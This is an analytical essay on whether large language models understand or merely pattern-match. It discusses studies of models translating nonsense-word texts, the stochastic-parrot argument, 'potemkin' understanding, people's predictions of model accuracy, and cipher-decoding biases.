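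Gilestro's clearest example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. Printers refused to publish her poems in 1772 because they did not believe an African woman could have written them. In Gilestro's account, eighteen prominent men then questioned her and signed a statement that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". He accepted that the poems existed, but no poem she wrote could have changed his verdict. Gilestro says the comparison concerns only the form of the reasoning, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people are not comparable to anything in the debate about AI.

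An experiment with bumblebees shows how evidence can distinguish copying from something more flexible. Bees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When tested alone, they rolled the closest ball, although the demonstrator had moved one further away. A bee that was only copying would have gone to the further ball. Anyone who still calls this behaviour imitation should be able to say what a bee would have to do to show more than that.

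Gilestro similarly asks sceptics about language models to name a result that would change their minds before they see the outcome. A researcher should be able to test for that result, and the sceptics should accept it as evidence in a person or an animal too. Luciano Floridi, for instance, argues that language models lack intelligence because they work on the form of texts and not on their meaning. Gilestro replies that Floridi never says what a model would have to do to show that it was working on meaning, so Floridi's conclusion follows from his definitions whatever the models do.

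If "real" understanding is something extra that makes no difference to a system's behaviour or to anything we could find inside it, then every observation is equally probable with or without it, and the likelihood ratio is always 1. No evidence could show that a model lacks it or that a person has it. Gilestro concludes that we should stop appealing to it when we ask whether a system is intelligent.

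### When origin is a good reason

People can draw different conclusions from the same behaviour without applying a double standard. A signature deserves less trust once we know a forger has practised it. Schwitzgebel and Pober reason the same way about robots built to mimic people.

Gilestro imagines finding an existing language model on an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal workings but no known history. He expects that many people would then think it more likely to be intelligent. He does not call this inconsistent, and he accepts that how a system was built is evidence about it.

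The reply to the mimicry trap depends on whether the difference in origin explains the behaviour. It did not in Wheatley's case, because she had learned from books and teaching, as white poets had, and no one took their education as a sign that they could not really write poetry. A language model's training does explain why it sounds like a person, so that resemblance should count for less as evidence.

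People who learn how a text was made should not discount abilities that the model also shows on new questions. Gilestro similarly argues that it is good practice to check whether a model has seen the test questions, but that rejecting every success because the model learned from text would also mean rejecting the successes of human mathematicians, who learned from textbooks.

In one of his examples, six language models rated the credibility of news sources and agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues, who ran the study, called the models' performance an "illusion of knowledge" because the models relied on associations between words. The sources' reputations may well have been in the training text, but a person who knew them from years of reading newspapers would count as well informed. The objection is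 a better reason to doubt that the models had checked the sources, which is a different ability from knowing their reputations.

Gilestro also treats it as a warning sign when a critic objects to how a system does something rather than to what it does. His suspicion is fair when the question is competence. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly across many environments, and by this definition a system's method doesn't matter. But the critic's objection is fair when the question is whether a model thinks as people do, because that depends on its method.

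## Language models that translate nonsense words

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in English texts with invented ones and asked language models to turn the result back into normal English. The models often produced a text that was recognisably about the same thing as the original. Critics of language models often say that they are "just" matching patterns. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas agree that models match patterns, but they regard this as an ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it.

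Gary Lupyan is a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Blaise Agüera y Arcas works at Google, which makes the Gemini models that produced some of the translations, so he has a professional interest in how capable such models appear.

Lupyan and Yang (2026) call texts altered with invented words "Jabberwockified", after Lewis Carroll's poem about slithy toves that gyre and gimble in the wabe. Readers can tell from the grammar that toves are things and that gyring is something they do. Some of Carroll's words also hint at their meaning, such as "slithy", which combines "slimy" and "lithe". *Meaning Beyond Lexicality*, a study with 18 language models, suggests that even the form of an invented word can carry some meaning. In a larger follow-up, *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang tried to remove this clue by choosing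 invented words that resemble few or no English words, such as "grolk" and "croile", and telling the models to ignore any resemblance that remained.

### A football report in invented words

One of the texts in the January paper was an ESPN report about the Pittsburgh Steelers trading for a player called Smith. The altered version kept most grammatical words, such as "the", "he" and "in which", along with word endings, punctuation, capital letters and numerals. Nearly every other word became an invented one, and a word that occurred twice became the same invented word both times. These are some of the phrases, with the translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

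| Original | Altered text | Gemini's translation |
|---|---|---|
| the Steelers are dealing for Smith at his absolute peak | the Ghinch are scranking for Sheight at his meethe skounge | the Giants are gunning for [Name] at his next game |
| a career year in which he recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards | a fegg weash in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | a great season in which he had 88 receptions for 884 yards |
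| seven years of relative mediocrity | phelse weashs of plulk scrowth | earlier seasons of steady growth |
| a one-year extension for $12 million | a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose | a one-year deal for $12 million |

A football fan could work out the phrase about receptions from the remaining clues. A man did something 88 times "for" 884 of something else. American football reports sum up a receiver's season this way, giving his catches and then his yards, and ten yards a catch is an ordinary average. If the subject is football, "the Ghinch" are probably a team, and a "thilm for $12 proose" is probably a contract. "Weash" occurs in three places, and "season" or "year" fits all of them. Each guess makes the others easier. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also describe the process as clues constraining each other, but they did not look inside Gemini to see whether it worked this way.

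Gemini could not have known which teams the report was about, and it named two other real ones. Its mistake about Smith's earlier seasons is more revealing. The reporter warned that the Steelers were paying for one great season after seven mediocre ones. In Gemini's version, Smith had a great season, "but that doesn't mean" we should forget his steady growth before it. The altered text still contained the words "but that doesn't", which signal a criticism when they follow praise. Gemini recovered the topic, the figures and the style of a sports report, but not the reporter's argument.

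### Could the models have remembered the texts?

A model that had seen a text in training might recognise it despite the invented words. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas accept that this may have happened with a passage about American law, and compare it to recognising "Happy Birthday" when someone whistles it off-key. They also tried replacing every content word in that passage with BLANK. The result began "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro correctly translated this as a statement that federal law in the United States takes precedence over state law.

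Gemini also wrote that Massachusetts had passed a law about labels on cigarette packages and that federal courts had blocked it. The law in the original passage was also a Massachusetts labeling law blocked by federal courts, but it covered hearing aids. Nothing in a row of blanks indicates Massachusetts. Gemini may have memorized the passage, or it may have drawn on what it had learned about American law, since the Supreme Court struck down some of Massachusetts' restrictions on cigarette advertising in 2001.

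To rule out the possibility that the models had memorised the text itself, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tested the football report on the day ESPN posted it. They also used a Reddit post a few days old, asking whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version as a question about whether the flavouring MSG was safe to eat in the United States. When they restored one word, changing "in the Splud" to "in the Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef that followed the original closely. It changed the food, the shop and the languages to suit the country, whereas ELIZA's rules would have handled "Splud" and "Netherlands" identically.

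Unpublished student essays were another control. In one example from Lupyan and Yang, "we are haiveed to Wourge Phrear-gwurr" became "we meet a man, Chow". The original had "Chow Mo-wan", and no one could get "Chow" from "Phrear-gwurr" by grammar. But Chow Mo-wan is the main character of Wong Kar-wai's film *In the Mood for Love*, which people have written a great deal about. The model had not been trained on the essay, but it had probably been trained on text about the film, and it seems to have recognised the story.

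The January paper includes a passage from an unpublished text, which may be a better control because its events don't seem to come from a well-known story. On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything, but earlier in the passage a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". With that context, a model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

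The January paper also includes part of a game called *The Gostak*, written largely in invented words that players have to learn by trying out commands. After reading "A gitch tunks you", a language model typed "Tunik gitch", and the game rejected the misspelt verb. After ten minutes of play, the model correctly described a "dape" as a command, but many of its other definitions were as vague as "an action related to interaction with gitches". It was therefore worse at using the words than the translations might lead us to expect.

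### The fuller results

The January paper gave only a few examples in detail, with a full account to follow. Much of that account appeared in February, when Lupyan and Yang reported results for 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and podcast transcripts. A comparison of different models is still to come.

Lupyan and Yang measured success with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from a text. Texts about similar things get similar lists, and identical texts get a similarity of 1. GPT-5.1's translations had an average similarity of 0.59 to the originals. Even a generic translation would resemble other texts of its kind, so they also compared each translation with a random passage from the same genre, and the average was 0.43. The difference of 0.16 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the measure is crude. In the middle of its range, a translation with the right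 gist and wrong details can score about the same as one with some correct details and the wrong gist.

In another of their examples, the model turned a sentence about an old mare grazing in a hillside pasture into one about a woman pacing in a small room. When it had more of the passage, it produced a sentence about a young person playing near a path. The similarity rose from 0.37 to 0.64, although neither translation mentions a horse or a pasture.

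The study also compared nine pairs of passages on matching topics. One passage in each pair came from a source in OpenAI's training data, and the other came from an unpublished student essay. The familiar passages scored 0.69 on average and the new ones 0.61. This difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out an effect of familiarity. The new passages still scored well, so the models could recover much of a text without having seen it before.

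Translations got worse when Lupyan and Yang removed prepositions and auxiliary verbs, or punctuation, or capital letters and numerals. Replacing every content word with BLANK did not reliably change the average quality, although this hid which words were repeated. But quality varied more, and some passages became unrecoverable while others were translated much better.

Models with only pre-training could not do the task, and ordinary assistant models did it badly. The only models that succeeded were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to the January paper, models can do this "without any special training". No one seems to have trained them on invented words, but the successful models were trained on much more than next-word prediction.

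### "A very human one"

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas write that the process behind the translations "appears to be a very human one". They base this partly on the linguist Adele Goldberg's theory that people learn a language by learning many patterns, from fixed idioms such as "kick the bucket" to general templates. "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin" share a template, and someone who hears an unfamiliar verb in that template can guess that one person is providing another with something.

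Young children also use grammar this way. In a 1950s experiment, the psychologist Roger Brown showed children aged three to five a picture of hands kneading confetti in a bowl. When he asked about "sibbing", they took the word to mean the action. When he asked about "a sib", they took it to mean an object, and when he asked about "any sib", a substance.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also point out that we can read a blurred word with the help of the words around it, and that everyday reasoning often departs from the rules people claim to follow. Nearly all adults in Lupyan's experiments could say what makes a number even, but some still thought numbers like 798 were odd, which is good evidence that people rely on patterns.

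But people largely can't do the translation task. Lupyan and Yang assume that their readers will make no sense of the altered texts, and call the models' performance "clearly superhuman". The best evidence that people can do something similar is an experiment in which adults read a children's story of about 600 words, many of them invented. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket", compared with none of the people who had not read the story. Picking the right category for one word is much easier than reconstructing a paragraph, and no one has yet given people the passages that the models translated.

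If a model processed text exactly as people do, we would expect it to fail where people fail. Its success is therefore less probable if it processes text that way than if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is below 1. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas have a looser similarity in mind. They suggest that models may have learned mostly the same patterns as people but can use them more effectively, or that models have learned more complex patterns because they were trained on much more text. Either would explain the translations, so we can't tell from the translations alone which is right.

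The comparison with blurred words also fits the later results poorly. We usually recognise a blurred word at once, but only models that reason at length did well on the altered texts. They might be doing something more like what people do when they solve a crossword. Researchers could test this by giving people the passages, a pencil and plenty of time, and checking whether removing the punctuation or the prepositions harms their translations as it harms the models'.

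### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known version of the claim that language models only match patterns. "Stochastic" means random, and a parrot can repeat speech without understanding it. The paper describes a language model as stitching together forms of language from its training data, according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning".

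In lecture slides, Emily Bender (2024), a computational linguist at the University of Washington, supports this by defining meaning as a relationship between the forms of language, such as marks on a page, and something outside language. By this definition, a network trained only on text gets the marks but not what they are about. She grants that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, so the text contains clues to meaning, but she doesn't think picking up these clues amounts to understanding. On this view, a model could write perfectly about coffee without anything connecting the word "coffee" to the drink, and the reader supplies the connection, as ELIZA's users did.

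The argument also explains how a model can be fluent and wrong. If nothing connects its sentences to the world, the same process produces true and false ones. At a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The comparison goes too far, because a Magic 8 Ball would not turn "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into receptions and yards. She could defend the weaker claim that a model can produce a true answer without having checked it against anything.

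The translations are strong evidence against literal parroting. "Plonges" and "spelchs" did not appear in the training text, so the model could not have relied on how often they appeared with other words. It had to use something more abstract, such as the way sports reporters give a player's statistics. Someone defending the 2021 paper could reply that it was about the models of its time, and that models with only pre-training fail this task. That is a fair point about earlier models, but it concedes that the claim does not describe the reasoning models people use now. The failure of pre-trained models is also hard to interpret, because they often continue a document instead of following instructions.

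This evidence doesn't refute Bender's argument about meaning. A model that turns altered text into English is still turning one text into another, and nothing in the experiment connects "yards" to a field. But we can now infer less from the argument about what models can do. Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had used a similar argument to draw conclusions about performance. According to a comment quoted in *hunting undead stochastic parrots*, they claimed in 2020 that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". That claim turned out to be false. If understanding requires a connection to the world that text alone can't provide, a model might lack understanding and still translate, calculate and answer new questions well.

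The 2021 paper also warns that people attribute meaning to text that no one intended to communicate. A humanities scholar writing in Startwords' *mapping latent spaces* finds this less troubling, because historians regularly find meaning in folktales, ruins and political trends that had no single author with a clear purpose. This supports reading a model's output as meaningful, but it doesn't show that the model understands it, since historians can also learn a great deal from ruins, which understand nothing.

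### What a network learns in order to predict

Some defenders of the parrot metaphor base their argument on the fact that developers train models to predict the next piece of text. In *Against LLM Reductionism*, Grunewald (2023) replies that the goal of training doesn't tell us what the trained system does. Evolution selected our ancestors for how many descendants they left, but people don't spend their lives calculating how to have more children. They want food, company and sex, and some use contraception. Training can similarly give a network any ability that helps it predict text.

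In one experiment Grunewald describes, researchers trained a small language model on records of games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and capture their opponent's. The network received only lists of moves, but it learned something about the board those moves referred to. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

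This weakens the idea that a system trained on forms can learn only about forms, but it doesn't show that a language model represents the world equally well. A list of Othello moves determines the whole position, whereas writing about the world is incomplete and often wrong. Grunewald accepts this and expects models to represent the world imperfectly but well enough to be useful.

### What "pattern matching" covers

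A system that matches patterns may be doing one of several different things. One is retrieving something it has stored, as GPT-5.1 did when it turned "My skelt's swoaf frurg being Strizz" into "My father's family name being Pirrip", from the opening of *Great Expectations*. This was the only passage it recovered completely. Recognising the novel from its grammar is impressive, but a model that had never read the book could not have worked out the name "Pirrip". Block's imaginary machine only retrieves, printing stored conversations.

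A system may also interpolate, which means handling a new case by blending similar ones it has seen. An estate agent does this when pricing a house from recent sales in the same street. The football translation looks like interpolation, because Gemini had never seen that report but had seen many like it. Interpolation works well for typical cases but tends to make unusual ones more typical, which would also explain why Gemini replaced seven mediocre years with "steady growth", a phrase that would suit many other players.

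Rule-like generalisation goes further, because a rule also works for cases that don't resemble the examples. Grunewald describes a tiny network that researchers trained to add numbers up to 112, starting again from 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12, so 100 plus 50 makes 37. The network soon got all its training sums right but still failed on others, as if it had memorised the answers. After much more training, it suddenly got almost all the other sums right too. The researchers found that it had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. The network was built in a similar way to a language model, though it wasn't one, and it shows that training can replace memorised answers with a general method.

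Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked for rule-like behaviour in language models. They described fictional languages with rare or unknown features and asked models to follow the rules without examples of correct output. A model that relied on familiar word patterns would often get the wrong answer. They tested GPT-4o and several openly available models, including one with no assistant training, 50 times on each rule. For most rules, the outputs of most models shifted towards what the instructions asked for, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

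These are early results from a preprint, and the models often failed. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction even when familiar text would suggest a different response, and they say this is not evidence of human-equivalent understanding. They also point out that if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, nearly everything in their experiment counts as pattern matching, including applying the rules correctly.

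Calling something "just pattern matching" therefore means very little until the speaker explains which patterns they mean and what the system should be unable to do. If they mean retrieval, the model should fail on texts it has never seen, and GPT-5.1 did not. If they mean interpolation, it should do well on typical material and make mistakes on unusual material, which fits the football report. People could test that prediction on many more texts. If they mean any use of regularities, the description also applies to human thought, so adding "just" doesn't rule out any ability that people have.

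### From language models back to people

The idea that people also match patterns can lead to the belief that they work like language models. *In defense of stochastic parrots* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u". In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) defines LLMorphism as the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. The similarity between how people and language models talk leads to both this bias and anthropomorphism, in which people see a human mind in a machine.

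Capraro objects that similar language can come from very different processes. People learn to talk as living creatures with needs, emotions and social obligations, and others hold them responsible for what they say. He worries that if people come to believe that thinking is producing plausible text, they may confuse a doctor's or lawyer's fluency with expertise and find it easier to see workers as replaceable. He presents these effects as hypotheses, since no one has yet measured how common this belief is.

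He does not reject every comparison, because people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas mostly make acceptable comparisons, since they base their claims about human reasoning on experiments with people. But matching patterns is weak evidence that language models work like people, because ELIZA matched patterns too.

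## Correct definitions followed by mistakes people would not make

People who can define a haiku precisely can usually recognise one too, so a teacher who hears a good definition seldom checks further. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this shortcut works for language models. The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but then often failed to use them. For example, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then failed to produce rhyming words for a poem in that scheme and, when asked, seemed to recognise that they did not rhyme. The paper calls such failures "potemkins", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

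### Why a short exam works for people

An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it still tells us a lot about what people understand, because people misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

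The formal version starts with the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as all short poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each string a 1 if it counts as an instance and a 0 if it doesn't. Only one interpretation, *f\**, is correct. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f\** on every question in *S* is *f\**.

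Suppose, for illustration, that people misunderstand ABAB in only three ways. Some expect AABB, some expect ABBA, and some accept any poem with two rhyming pairs. An exam asks whether two poems are ABAB:

| Line endings | Correct answer | Expects AABB | Expects ABBA | Accepts any two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| day, night, way, light | yes | no | no | yes |
| day, way, night, light | no | yes | no | yes |

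The two questions together are a keystone because nobody with one of these misunderstandings answers both correctly. Both are needed, since people who accept any two pairs answer the first correctly, and people who expect ABBA answer the second correctly.

A machine might apply the rule correctly except that it accepts every poem about the sea. It would pass the exam as long as neither poem was about the sea, and no examiner would think of adding a sea poem, because no student makes this mistake. The machine would then agree with *f\** on the whole keystone although its *f* is not *f\**, which is the definition of potemkin understanding. The exam is valid for models when *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that language models can have, is the same as *F*ₕ. It would be enough for every interpretation in *F*ₗ to also be in *F*ₕ.

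*Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives another formal account of understanding, which requires a system to score well on average over every question about a subject. Since nobody can ask them all, the paper suggests that an answer with an explanation can stand in for the answers to many similar questions. This works only if the system then answers those questions as its explanation implies.

### Testing the definitions

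Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. When a model defined a concept correctly, they gave it three tasks that required using the concept. It had to judge whether examples were genuine, and write an example that met constraints such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". It also had to edit an example, for instance by completing a haiku with a piece missing.

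| Task | Published rate | Wrong answers | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% | DeepSeek-R1, 24% | Qwen2-VL, 33% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 23% | Qwen2-VL, 62% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29% | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 52% |

The published rate for judging examples is twice the error rate. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the doubling gives a model that guesses a score of 1. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the failures look bigger, and halves the rates for all three tasks. But only the rate for judging examples needs halving, because the other two were not doubled. Claude's rate for writing examples of the 12 literary techniques was 0.42, which is already the plain error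 rate of 5 wrong out of 12.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. GPT-4o failed 7 of 9 times when writing examples from game theory, and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time. When writing examples of psychological biases, GPT-4o failed 2 of 11 times and Claude never failed.

We can use these figures to estimate how strongly a correct definition predicts a good example. Out of 1,000 definitions, about 942 would be right, and the model would then write a good example in about 565 of those cases and a bad one in 377. Suppose the models also failed in all 58 cases where the definition was wrong, which would make a correct definition as informative as possible. The models would then have given a correct definition before every good example and before 377 of the 435 bad ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. For these models, a correct definition was almost no evidence that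 the model could write a good example, because nearly all the definitions were correct.

Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated a stricter exam, in which a model had to define a concept and judge several examples correctly to get credit for it, but its later answers were only modestly better. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), giving models definitions often made their explanations much better without making their classifications more accurate.

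Exam results may still be some evidence of understanding. In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had models explain a topic, write questions about their own explanation and then answer them. The models were better at explaining than at answering. But a model's score on this test predicted its score on MMLU-Pro, a standard multiple-choice exam, so the models that made better use of their own explanations tended to do better on the exam.

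### People who can define but not apply

Mancoridis and colleagues write that GPT-4o's combination of right and wrong answers about ABAB is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", but they did not give the tasks to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* replies that students memorise definitions for exams all the time without being able to apply them. Some adults in Lupyan's experiments, for example, could define an even number but thought 798 was odd. Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this, granting that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until we had seen the student use it a few times.

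Some of the tasks would be hard even for people who understood the concept. One asked for a game in which a player's best strategy at equilibrium is to choose the first action with a given probability. That probability depends on the *other* player's payoffs, so the model had to work backwards from the probability to the payoffs. A good economics student might well fail at the first attempt. For the psychological biases, three experts judged whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, for example, "naive cynicism", and their majority view was treated as the right answer. Models disagreed with the majority 31% to 41% of the time, but the experts may have disagreed with one another too.

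The formal definition is also too strict to distinguish misunderstanding from carelessness. It requires an interpretation to be right about every string, so a mathematician who misjudges even one example would count as not having the concept.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring confusion. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether each was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%, but o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. GPT-4o contradicted itself so often that it is hard to say it had any single interpretation of these concepts, right or wrong.

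One explanation is that a model without a separate reasoning stage can't cross out a bad rhyme and try again the way a person writing a poem can. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, another forum post, says that reasoning models do better at tasks like these because they can check their work. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length and rarely contradicted itself, but it was wrong 52% of the time when editing examples, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant model.

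A failure can also come from a habit. For at least a year, ChatGPT tended to write rhyming verses when asked for a non-rhyming poem, even though it could identify the rhymes. An early GPT-3 model without the same assistant training wrote non-rhyming poems easily, so the later models had probably acquired a strong habit of rhyming rather than lost the concept.

In the third experiment, which was automated, a model that answered an exam question correctly had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers, along with versions containing a deliberate error. About 31% of its grades were wrong, counting its own answers as correct and the altered versions as incorrect. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses any mistake the model makes and then fails to notice. But the instructions told the model to accept an answer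 only if all the reasoning was also correct, so a strict grader could reject a right answer over a detail.

In one example, Claude correctly says that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then invents a family reunion where someone says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers", and answers that the two are third cousins. The answer is right, but Claude marks it wrong when grading it. Many people who know what a second cousin is would also have to draw a family tree to be sure.

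The LessWrong post guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, which is plausible. To test this, researchers would have to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly, then compare how many questions each group got wrong and which ones. If people also failed mainly at the equilibrium games and the cousins, the models' mistakes would not be evidence of an alien way of understanding.

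### What people expect after one good answer

People outside research usually ask a model something, see how well it does and decide what else to trust it with, rather than giving it an exam. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that decision. Vafa and Mullainathan also worked on the potemkin study a year later.

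Each participant saw a question and estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which ones would change people's minds. By BERT's estimates, people revised their view 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. This difference makes sense if people reason about models as they would about a student. We learn little about a student's chemistry when they name a colour correctly, but we have reason to doubt it when they get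 the colour wrong.

Language models do not always meet these expectations. Llama-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, correctly answered which position Claire was playing after several swaps in a football match, but got Alice's position wrong in an almost identical question. It also gave the right answer about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two people had clearly done something wrong. One had stuck a knife in someone's heart, and the other had taken away a son's games for skipping school.

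A more capable model can therefore give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user gives the first model 100 arithmetic problems and gets 100 right answers. The user reasonably assumes that the second model can do all of calculus, gives it 100 problems each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, and gets 100 wrong answers.

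To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored people's predictions with the formula

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight given to the model's wrong answers. A person should rely on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model). GPT-4 was right more often, but people were also more likely to be confident when it was wrong.

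This result is only suggestive, because the difference at the 99% threshold is small and the calculation uses BERT's estimates of what people would think. A smaller experiment compared models with people more directly. Participants saw answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or an AI system had given them, and predicted whether the same source would get another question right. Their confidence predicted whether people would be right better than it predicted whether models would. Rambachan says in MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* that people's way of generalising fails because models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would".

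This helps explain why a good answer can feel like more evidence than it is. We have learned from years of dealing with other people which abilities go together, so a reader who is impressed by a model's explanation of Hume will expect the model to have moral judgment too. That expectation adds to the effect of easy reading, since even a plainly written, correct answer can be a poor guide to the next one. Vafa and his co-authors note that people's expectations may change as they get to know language models better.

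### Common sentences and rare ones

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) gave an influential early account of where such surprising failures come from. It argues that we can understand language models better by asking what problem they were trained to solve, which was to predict each piece of a text from the pieces before it (autoregression).

They tested this with tasks such as shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu", and a shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns it into "png". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but the models of the time were more accurate when the decoded message was likely English text than when it was unlikely. They also did better with rot-13, which people have long used online to hide spoilers, than with rarely used shifts.

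Bayes' rule suggests why this could happen:

$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{message}) \times P(\text{message})$$

If a system decodes exactly, the first factor on the right is zero for every message except the correct one, so it doesn't matter how common the message is. Suppose a network decodes imprecisely, so that the first factor is 0.6 for the correct word and 0.4 for a similar one. If the wrong word is ten times as common in text, the products are 0.6 and 4, and the network gives the wrong word a probability of 87%. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to isolate the second kind of influence. Small models are given random strings of letters and have to identify the shift that produced them. No shift is more plausible than another, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

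Training a model to reason reduced the effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the cipher test with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable, both on this test and on tasks such as reversing a list of words, as if these were harder problems. In *CipherBank* (2025), models often made mistakes on names, which are hard to guess from the rest of a message.

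A person decoding by hand would probably also do better when the sentence makes sense, because its meaning helps to catch slips. So the models' errors might differ from ours more in size than in kind. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland compared people and models on one new task, which the people learned by doing and the models through further training. People generalised well from what they had learned, but the models mostly did not. Prior expectations also influenced the models more.

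McCoy and his co-authors intended their results partly as criticism, but they also found it remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word could decode rot-13 at all.

### Hard problems solved and easy ones missed

GPT-4o, Llama-2 and o1 are old models, and their failures are a poor guide to what models can do in 2026. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of its hardest part, Tier 4, when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch had corrected the problems in between, but corrections can't account for a rise this large.

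This is strong evidence of competence in mathematics. A solution at this level may depend on dozens of definitions, and a system that misapplied 40% of them would almost never reach the right answer. If GPT-6 Astra has potemkins in mathematics, they must be rare or involve concepts that these problems don't require.

A model can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without being better than them at that ability, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. The article also describes a test of 11 language models in which changing the order of the multiple-choice answers could affect their scores.

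Nobody seems to have repeated the definition or cipher tests on the leading models of 2026, but researchers have found other tasks that these models fail. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) gave six of them 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. The exam did not include GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months later.

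This direct comparison with people shows the models making mistakes that people hardly ever make. But the mistakes may come from how the models take in images, and a mathematician with poor eyesight can still understand geometry. Different models also tended to solve different problems, so they don't seem to share one alternative way of seeing.

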